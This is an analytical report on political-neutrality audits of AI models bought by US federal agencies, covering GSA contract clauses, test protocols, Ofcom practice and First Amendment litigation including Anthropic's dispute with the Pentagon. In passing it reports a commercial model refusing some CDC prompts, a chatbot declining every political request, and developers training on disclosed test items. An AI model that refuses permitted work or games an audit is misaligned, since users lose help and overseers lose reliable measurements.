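As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have announced a neutrality audit of a language model, or suspended or terminated a contract over one. The closest case is the break with Anthropic that Burr described, which reportedly concerned the uses Anthropic would permit, not its models' politics. An agency could have run tests without telling anyone, because the federal rules don't require it to publish the results.

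### GSA's right to test

GSA's March draft allowed the government to run automated assessments of a contractor's AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks". The contractor had to provide the tools for this, but the government did not have to reveal its questions or methods. A contractor could therefore fail a test it had never seen. If the agency terminated the contract over the Unbiased AI Principles, the contractor had to pay the reasonable cost of removing the system.

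The June draft kept the unannounced tests but added some protection for contractors. As Crowell & Moring explained, a contractor would owe removal costs only if it had received specific written notice and failed to fix the problem. The government would also have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding.

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | At any time; basis disclosed if the government acts on a finding of bias | Right to test kept |
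| Suspension of use | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | "At any time" |
| Removal costs after termination for cause | No cap | Capped, and only after notice and a failure to remediate | At most 25% of the affected order |

In *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), ACT, the trade group for small developers, objected that disclosure would come too late, when the government was already pursuing termination. The June draft also set no minimum time for repairs. ACT expected contractors to raise their prices to cover the risk, and small firms without large legal departments to avoid the contracts.

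ACT accepted that the government has a reason to hide specific questions, since developers could otherwise train their models on them. As a compromise, it proposed a general description of the test, fixed when the parties sign the contract. This seems right, because a description such as "paired requests on 60 policy topics, with a maximum gap of five points" gives a developer a target without revealing any questions.

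The October clause limits what a contractor would owe in removal costs, to at most $500,000 on a $2 million order. But Will reported that the government may now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance issues. For neutrality, this power probably matters more than termination. The contractor must now make only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity, and a low score on a political test would be weak evidence that it hadn't. Suspension requires no breach, so an official who disliked a model's answers could stop its use without showing anyone the test.

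### Objections from resellers and civil-liberties groups

Many federal contractors sell software built on another company's model. The March draft made them responsible for that company's compliance, which they often cannot check. In October, GSA instead required only "best efforts" to vet subcontractors. Contractors must also document these checks and report any material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

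ACT's stronger argument about the June draft was that a small firm building on an open-weight model can't prove what the original developer intended. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, likewise called the obligations for open-weight developers unworkable. A developer that has posted its weights online for free may have no contract with the seller, and little reason to sign one. ACT also argued that almost every developer would violate the ban on introducing ideology through training data, because all of them choose their data deliberately. This argument is weaker because the ban covered only partisan or ideological judgments, and a developer can choose texts deliberately without trying to favour a party.

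The Business Software Alliance (BSA) wanted GSA to exempt companies that only deliver an LLM service, unless they build and run custom systems for the government. The exemption goes too far, because a reseller's system prompt can slant a neutral model. A fairer rule would make each company responsible for what it controls. The reseller can test the finished product and disclose its own prompts and filters, and the developer can account for the model's training.

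Civil-liberties groups worried more about the government's discretion. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology named the Unbiased AI Principles as a key concern in a joint letter. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that officials could label some content "ideological" and refuse to work with the vendor on that basis. McSherry wanted requirements that contractors and "the relatively educated public" could understand. A secret benchmark doesn't meet that standard, even if it is carefully designed.

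### Vendor, agency or independent body

| Auditor | Access | Expertise | Incentive | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Weights, training records and unreleased versions | High | To pass | To please whichever administration is buying |
| Buying agency | The product as configured, and records of its use | Varies, often low | To keep a useful product running | Direct, since its leaders serve the president |
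| Independent body | Whatever the contract or the law grants | Can hire specialists | Depends on who pays | Lower if its funding and appointments are secure |

The vendor is best placed to find and fix a bias, because it can test every version before release. It can also open its method to criticism, as Anthropic did by publishing its prompts. But a vendor that chooses the topics, the grader and the version to submit has too many ways to improve its own result.

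The agency knows what its employees ask and which system prompt they use, but it has a stake in the result. Under Order 14319, officials who work for the president judge whether a model is unfair to one political side, which may be the president's own. ACT pointed out that test methods could change with the administration, or because an official resented how a company had negotiated.

An independent body can detect political skew without special access. The Dutch data protection authority used only the public versions of four chatbots to show that two parties dominated their voting advice, but it would have needed the developers' records to explain the cause. A federal audit body would need a contractual right to see those records and to publish its findings.

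Neutrality audits could follow the model of FedRAMP, the US federal programme for approving cloud services, under which vendors have long hired accredited outside firms to assess their security. These firms have a reason to be lenient because the companies they assess pay them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Assigning assessors at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce the problem. However, neutrality has no equivalent of the agreed list of controls that security assessors use, so two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts.

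### Broadcast impartiality in the United Kingdom

Britain's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, has judged political impartiality for two decades without a score. The Communications Act 2003 requires licensed broadcasters to show "due impartiality" on matters of political controversy. Under Ofcom's code, "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme, and broadcasters need not give every view equal time. What is due also depends on the type of programme and the audience's likely expectations.

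Ofcom mostly acts on complaints, which viewers should normally send within 20 working days of a broadcast. Television companies must keep recordings for 60 days, so Ofcom can watch what aired. If Ofcom sees a possible breach, it invites the broadcaster to respond, sends it a preliminary view, considers its reply and publishes a decision with reasons. For serious breaches, Ofcom can impose a fine or, in extreme cases, revoke the licence.

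In February 2024, the news channel GB News broadcast an hour-long programme in which an audience questioned the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Ofcom received 547 complaints. It did not object to the format in principle, but found that neither the audience nor the presenter had challenged Sunak enough, and that the channel had not included other views in the programme or in a clearly linked one. It fined GB News £100,000. A rule requiring equal speaking time would have been useless, because nearly every interview with a politician would break it.

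Publishing the reasons for a ruling also lets courts review them. In February 2025 the High Court overturned two other rulings against GB News because Ofcom had applied a rule for news programmes to a current-affairs show.

Federal agencies already have part of this system, since M-26-04 requires them to give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency could add the rest by saving the conversation and the system prompt, letting the vendor respond, and publishing a short ruling without personal details. Developers would probably learn more about what "neutral" means in a benefits office from a few dozen rulings on real answers than from another definition.

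Complaints can't replace testing, though. Thousands of people may see the same broadcast, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who can't know that someone with the opposite request got better help. Paired prompts detect that difference. The British system also isn't free of politics, since a government minister appoints Ofcom's chair.

### A possible protocol

No federal agency has published a full procedure for a neutrality audit. The one below combines the federal documents, the research on testing and Ofcom's practice, and nobody has tried it. Suppose an agency is buying a writing and research assistant for its staff.

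1. *Scope.* The contract names the product version, the system prompt, the measures, the limits and the grader. The vendor hands over its own test results, and the developer keeps a change log.
2. *Assessor.* The agency draws an outside assessor at random from an accredited pool and pays through a common fund.
3. *Topics.* A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, plus some people from neither party, chooses 60 topics, mostly from the agency's real work. It also sorts questions into fact and opinion.
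4. *Prompts.* The assessor writes ten pairs per topic, and panellists from each party approve the wording of their side's requests. The assessor publishes half of the pairs and hides the rest.
5. *Rating.* An AI grader scores every pair. Human raters from both parties check a sample and judge perceived slant, without seeing the model's name.
6. *Results.* The assessor reports each measure separately, with its margin of error, and also by topic and for the public and hidden halves. A model passes a measure if the whole margin lies within the limit and fails if the whole margin lies outside it. Otherwise, the assessor runs more items at the vendor's expense.
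7. *Correction.* After a failure, the vendor receives written reasons and has 60 days to fix the problem. The assessor then retests the model on new hidden pairs. If it fails again, the agency suspends the affected function, and it terminates the contract only if the vendor refuses to act or the fault makes the whole product unusable.
8. *Appeal.* Three people who had no part in the audit hear the vendor's objections. They can strike out badly matched pairs, have the assessor recalculate the score, and publish their reasons. The vendor keeps its existing right to contest a termination before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

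The report might contain these invented results:

| Measure | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party balance: gap between the shares of 600 pairs that each side won | 5 points | 10.0 ± 2.9 points | Fail |
| Refusal parity: gap between the two refusal rates | 3 points | 0.7 ± 1.2 points | Pass |
| Perceived slant: gap between the shares of raters who saw a left-wing and a right-wing slant | 10 points | 4 ± 2 points | Pass |
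| Viewpoint diversity: weighted coverage on 60 open questions | At least 0.70 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | Pass |
| Accuracy: gap between facts awkward for the left and for the right | 5 points | 10 ± 11 points | Undecided |

The party balance result would follow if one side had the better answer in 72 pairs and the other in 12. The accuracy result comes from 57 correct answers out of 60 on one side and 51 out of 60 on the other. Reducing its margin of error to five points would take about 270 questions per side. Averaging the five measures would hide both the failure and the uncertainty. The margins of error for party balance and refusals are calculated as if the pairs were independent, so the real margins are probably wider.

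The limits are the weakest part of the protocol. Nothing in the order or the memorandum supports five points over three or eight, and whoever sets the limit largely decides which models pass. The panel is also vulnerable, because two parties can agree to leave out topics that embarrass both, and a few members from neither party may not be enough to stop them. The assessors also have to be accredited by someone who answers to politicians.

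Using several measures raises the chance that a model will fail by chance alone. If a model were exactly at the limit on all five, and the measures were independent, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of failing at least one. The retest in step 7 reduces that risk, but it adds to the cost, which would burden small vendors most. Agencies could spread the expense by sharing results for a common base model, but they would still have to test each product with its own system prompt.

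## What free-speech law allows

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for their speech or dictating what they say. It also applies when the government is a buyer, though less strictly than when it is a regulator, so an agency that penalises a vendor after it fails a neutrality audit may have to defend the decision in court. No court appears to have ruled on the neutrality requirement in Order 14319, so lawyers have to reason from cases about social media, family planning clinics, a Kansas rubbish collector and an insurance regulator.

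### Whether a model's output is speech

The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts, because legislators thought the platforms suppressed conservative views. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. Texas wanted a better balance of views on the platforms, and the majority wrote that the government may not change private speech to achieve the balance it prefers.

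A developer that writes behaviour guidelines and rewards some answers over others makes similar choices. On this reasoning, a law requiring every chatbot sold in the United States to treat both parties equally would probably be unconstitutional. The Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on steering AI outputs could face the same objection. The commission can still punish a company for lying about its product. A firm that advertises a neutral chatbot and deliberately slants it has deceived its customers, even if it has a right to slant the chatbot's answers.

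*Moody* doesn't settle the question for language models. The majority did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI program decide which posts are hateful. The same doubt could apply to chatbots, since developers choose very few of a chatbot's answers individually.

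In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output. The trial judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed and was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. But she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties later settled, so the ruling is weak authority either way.

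If courts follow *Moody*, the order's ban on intentional encoding will target the conduct with the best claim to free-speech protection. A political view that a developer builds in on purpose is much easier to describe as expression than a lean that nobody wanted and that comes from training texts. The government will therefore have to rely on its position as a buyer to defend the ban.

### What the government may demand as a buyer

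*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) gives a buyer the most freedom. A federal rule barred projects funded by family planning grants from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one. The Court upheld the rule 5–4, reasoning that the government could pay for one activity without paying for the alternative, and that clinics could still discuss abortion in separate projects with other money.

The Court has since treated *Rust* as a case about government speech, meaning that a government delivering its own message may choose what the message is. A chatbot that explains benefit rules under an agency's name fits this description well. An AI research assistant for an agency's staff is more like a reference book. The agency may choose which reference books to buy, and publishers have no right to have theirs chosen.

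The doctrine has limits even inside a government programme. In *Legal Services Corporation v. Velazquez* (2001), the Court struck down a rule that stopped publicly funded lawyers for the poor from challenging welfare laws, because those lawyers spoke for their clients, not the government. An agency that offered a chatbot to help citizens write appeals against its decisions arguably couldn't instruct the chatbot to leave out the best arguments against the agency's policies.

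*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) limits the conditions the government can attach to funding. Congress funded organisations that fought HIV abroad only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court struck down this condition for American organisations by six votes to two. An organisation can't hold a belief only while it is spending federal money, so the condition also controlled what it said with its own money. The Court held that the government may set conditions that define what it is paying for, but may not use the money to regulate speech outside the funded programme. It admitted that the line between the two is not always clear.

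The contractor's own opinions have some protection too. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county's commissioners had ended a rubbish hauler's contract after he criticised them. The Court held that a government may not terminate a contract in retaliation for speech on public matters unless its interests as a contracting party outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. It did not decide whether a bidder with no existing contract has the same right, which matters here because an agency would most naturally use a neutrality audit to choose between bidders.

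Under these cases, an agency can probably require even-handed answers in the work it pays for. It can't require the vendor to praise the Unbiased AI Principles, to stop criticising the president or to promise that its consumer chatbot will follow the same rules.

### A government version and a model sold to everyone

Some vendors already make a separate product for the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect a harmful request. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that records risk scores and can't affect the model's behaviour, and its usage policy has fewer restrictions. This difference affected the Centers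 for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial model it was using refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a more suitable set-up.

Suppose an agency tests a special version of this kind, finds that it helps one party more than the other, and insists that the vendor correct it. The agency is specifying a product that only the government uses, and the vendor can still sell the uncorrected model to everyone else. This is close to *Rust*, and the vendor would have a weak case.

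If a vendor sells one model to everyone and can pass the audit only by retraining it, the retraining would also change the answers that newspapers, schools and campaigns get. The vendor would cite *Alliance for Open Society* and argue that the government was using a contract to edit the vendor's speech to private customers. The government would reply that nobody has to bid, and that large buyers' specifications often change a manufacturer's whole product line.

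The first half of that reply is weak, since the HIV organisations could have turned down the money too, but the second half is better. The condition in *Alliance for Open Society* expressly covered the recipient's own beliefs, whereas a clause about the delivered model would affect other customers only if the vendor found it cheaper to maintain one version. A court would probably uphold the clause, particularly if the vendor could comply by adding a system prompt to the agency's copy.

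The clause's wording could change this result. A clause that tests the product as the agency will use it stays within the scope of the contract. However, Order 14319 directs agencies to buy models "developed in accordance with" its principles, and GSA's June draft listed the selection of training data among the ways slant can enter. Rules about how a developer trains its base model affect every customer of that model. Auditing configured outputs is therefore legally safer, and easier, than inspecting training choices.

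Demands for disclosure are easier to defend, though vendors may resist those too. xAI asked a district court to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what they use to train their models, arguing in part that the law compelled speech. The court refused, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported on the state's defence of that decision in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A federal agency that requests similar documents from its own bidders has a stronger legal case, because California's law applies even to companies that don't want the state's business.

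### When pressure becomes coercion

Officials can also influence a chatbot's answers without buying anything. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is the leading case on when persuasion becomes coercion. Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, wanted companies to stop doing business with the NRA, the main American gun-rights group. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would go easier on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise speech and try to persuade, but may not threaten legal or financial harm to suppress it. To distinguish the two, courts consider the official's power over the target, the tone of the message, whether it mentioned consequences, and whether the target took it as a threat.

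In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after some chatbots, asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, placed Donald Trump last. Bailey demanded internal records about how the companies shaped such answers. He suggested that they might have broken Missouri's consumer-protection law and could lose their legal immunity for content that others create. Microsoft got a letter although its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

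Missouri was not acting as a customer, so Bailey cannot rely on *Rust*. He had the power to sue the companies, objected to an opinion about a particular politician, and named the legal consequences, all of which count against him under *Vullo*. His best defence is that a state may investigate fraud, which could justify questions about false factual claims in a company's advertising. But it is a poor reason to investigate a ranking of presidents, which is a matter of opinion.

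No court appears to have ruled on Bailey's letters, but an investigation can violate the First Amendment even if it never leads to a penalty. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order blocking the Texas attorney general's demand for records from a liberal media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

### The Anthropic litigation

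Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test of these rules for an AI vendor, though it began over military uses, not political bias. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

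The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the firm a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Appeals under one of those statutes go only to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic sued both there and in California. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about Anthropic's speech.

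| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the label under a 2010 law | The label under a 2018 law |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | "Manipulation" of a product by anyone |
| Main reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
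| First Amendment | Violated | Not violated |
| Result | Actions unlawful; permanent injunction | Exclusion from Pentagon systems stands |

Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy, but they disagreed about what the company had suffered for. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), wrote that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". He pointed out that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon included it in a $200 million contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the new contract term.

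Judge Rita Lin made the same kind of argument about the restrictions in the California order. They had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high security clearance. Nobody there had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The official who wrote the memorandum justifying the label complained in it of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the label, the same official emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

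Lin's explanation is hard to reject for the broadest measures. A disagreement over military contract terms doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that supplies boots to the army couldn't buy Anthropic's software for its payroll. The contractual explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

Lin also decided that *Umbehr*'s balancing test didn't apply, because the government had gone beyond its power as a customer. It had permanently barred Anthropic from every agency, organised a boycott by private companies, and made a public example of the firm to deter others. Those are sovereign acts, which courts judge more strictly. Lin added that the government would have lost under the balancing test too. The order still leaves the Pentagon free to choose its AI vendor and end contracts lawfully.

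The D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law may matter more for neutrality than its First Amendment ruling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can "manipulate" its product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Every developer shapes its model through training, so an official might argue that a political lean is a supply-chain risk. But the law requires a significant national-security risk, which would be hard to show for a slanted essay on taxes. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts, as Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reports. She did not reach the First Amendment question.

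The litigation continues. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

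Neither ruling depended on whether Claude's answers are speech. The government won in Washington by separating what Anthropic said from the contract term the company refused. That separation would be much harder to make in a dispute over neutrality, because the term itself would concern the political content of the model's answers, and a court would have to consider the condition's scope.

The two rulings also suggest how an agency could protect an honest decision. If the agency sets a limit of five points before the test, measures a gap of ten and gives the vendor the results, it has good evidence that it acted because of the gap. But if its file also contains remarks about a "woke" company, a judge may still conclude that the audit was a pretext.

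### Vagueness and "ideological content"

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people have to guess what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they like. Courts apply this rule strictly to criminal laws and regulation of speech, but more leniently when the government is spending money. Congress told the federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants, and the Supreme Court upheld this requirement 8–1 in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998). The Court acknowledged that the words were imprecise and would have been a problem in a criminal law.

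*Finley* would help the government defend a word like "objectivity" in GSA's final clause. But the Court warned in *Finley* that the result might be different if officials used the standard to penalise unpopular viewpoints. A contractor who argued that the word was too vague would probably do better under contract law, where courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it.

That warning applies more directly to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Suppose an employee asks a chatbot why women earn less than men on average. One answer mentions discrimination along with differences in occupation and hours, and another leaves discrimination out. One official might call the first answer ideological because it brings in a concept from the left, while another might call the second ideological because it omits a cause that many economists study.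 To score the answers, each official must first decide what a normal account of the pay gap contains, and that decision is a political viewpoint. The text doesn't supply a baseline for "ideological", just as the executive order doesn't supply one for "manipulate".

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar word, "political", in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). Minnesota banned "political" badges and clothing inside polling places, and election officials decided what counted. The Court agreed that a state may keep campaigning out of a polling place, but struck down the ban 7–2 because officials had no workable way to apply it. The state's lawyer had told the justices that a shirt printed with the Second Amendment, on the right to bear arms, could be banned, while one with the First Amendment would be allowed.

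The government has more control over speech in polling places and federal contracts than in a public park, yet in *Mansky* the Court still rejected a ban on "political" apparel at polling places. The case concerned voters, not vendors, so it doesn't decide the question for procurement, but it suggests a remedy. The Court pointed to other states' laws that listed what voters couldn't wear, such as the names of candidates and parties. An agency could similarly replace "ideological content" with a list of things an auditor can recognise, such as an unrequested recommendation to vote for a party.

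### The fairness doctrine

The United States has tried to require political balance before. From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied the fairness doctrine, which required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and give a reasonable opportunity for opposing views. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC ordered it to give Cook time to reply. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The Court reasoned that because broadcast frequencies were scarce, the government could require licence holders to share them with other voices.

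Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court unanimously rejected a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers. Chatbots are closer to newspapers than to broadcasters, because users can choose among many models and a new one doesn't take a frequency away from anyone. A few companies dominate the chatbot market, but newspapers in 1974 were often local monopolies, and the Court did not consider that a sufficient reason to uphold the law.

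The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, after concluding that it discouraged the coverage it was supposed to promote. A station that broadcast one side of a dispute risked complaints, legal fees and demands for free airtime, and it could avoid most of this by not covering controversial subjects. A vendor facing a balance test has the same incentive to avoid political subjects, and could do so by having its chatbot decline every political request, as chatbot A did.

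Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later admitted that Democrats had used the fairness doctrine to harass right-wing stations with expensive complaints. Congress nonetheless voted in 1987 to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed the bill.

### Political misuse and partisan tools

Civil-liberties groups fear that the government could again put pressure on speech, this time through contracts. In an August letter to GSA, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three allies objected that the June draft invoked "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how to implement or measure either, and let the government judge compliance using its own benchmarks. An administration could use that discretion to push developers towards its own politics, and they would comply to avoid losing a contract. A developer that sells one model to everyone might then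 change it for everyone, so a purchasing rule could affect speech that the government has no power to regulate directly.

GSA later dropped most of the wording they objected to. The worry extends beyond the left. The libertarian Cato Institute joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of Anthropic. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists a brief supporting the Pentagon by Joel Thayer, the America First Policy Institute fellow who thought contractors fully understood the neutrality terms.

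There is a good argument for some kind of neutrality requirement. Taxpayers of every party pay for federal software, and many of them can't avoid using it. Someone applying for a federal disability benefit, for example, can't apply for it anywhere else. If the agency's chatbot gave fuller help to people who seemed to be Democrats, or included praise for the president in its answers, the agency would be misusing public money and authority. Without a requirement, the chatbot's neutrality would depend on the political preferences of an unelected vendor.

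The law already imposes a similar duty on federal employees. The Hatch Act restricts their partisan activities, and in *Civil Service Commission v. Letter Carriers* (1973) the Supreme Court upheld those restrictions because the public needs to trust that officials apply the law impartially. If the government can keep its own staff out of party politics, it can surely require the same of software that does part of their work. The restrictions also survived a vagueness challenge, largely because they covered fairly specific conduct, such as running a party's campaign or raising its funds, rather than requiring employees to be free of ideology.

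The civil-liberties groups' objection is therefore strongest against undefined standards and secret tests. It has the least force against a published rule about equal treatment, but it still applies, because someone has to choose which topics to test and how much difference in treatment to allow, and an administration can make those choices with a particular company in mind.

### How much each test leaves to officials

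The four tests differ in how many political judgments they require.

| Test | What officials decide in advance | What the grader judges |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal parity | Topics, matching requests, tolerance | Whether the model helped |
| Party balance | The same, plus criteria for a good answer | Whether both sides got equally good help |
| Median-voter matching | Electorate, poll, date, tolerance | How far the model's position is from the median |
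| Viewpoint diversity | List of views, minimum support | Whether the answer represents each view fairly |

Refusal parity leaves officials the least discretion. A grader doesn't need an opinion about taxes to see that a model wrote a speech for a tax cut but declined to write one against it. The test also doesn't prescribe what the model should write, so it interferes less with the developer's expression than the other tests do. Officials could still tilt the results by choosing the topics or deciding which requests are harmful. They would have much less opportunity to do so if both parties approved the prompts and the definition of a refusal were published in advance.

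Under median-voter matching, the government would require a model to express a particular opinion. A computer can measure how far the model's answers are from a poll result, but a test can impose a viewpoint even when it requires no judgment from a grader. For an agency's own chatbot, the requirement may be lawful government speech. For a vendor's general model, it would be the hardest of the four to defend.

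Party balance and viewpoint diversity fall in between. A party balance grader must judge the quality of political arguments, although comparing two answers to matching requests limits the scope for favouritism. Viewpoint diversity gives officials more discretion. Even if the list of views comes from a survey, an official could remove an inconvenient minority view without mentioning it by raising the minimum support from 5 to 15 per cent.
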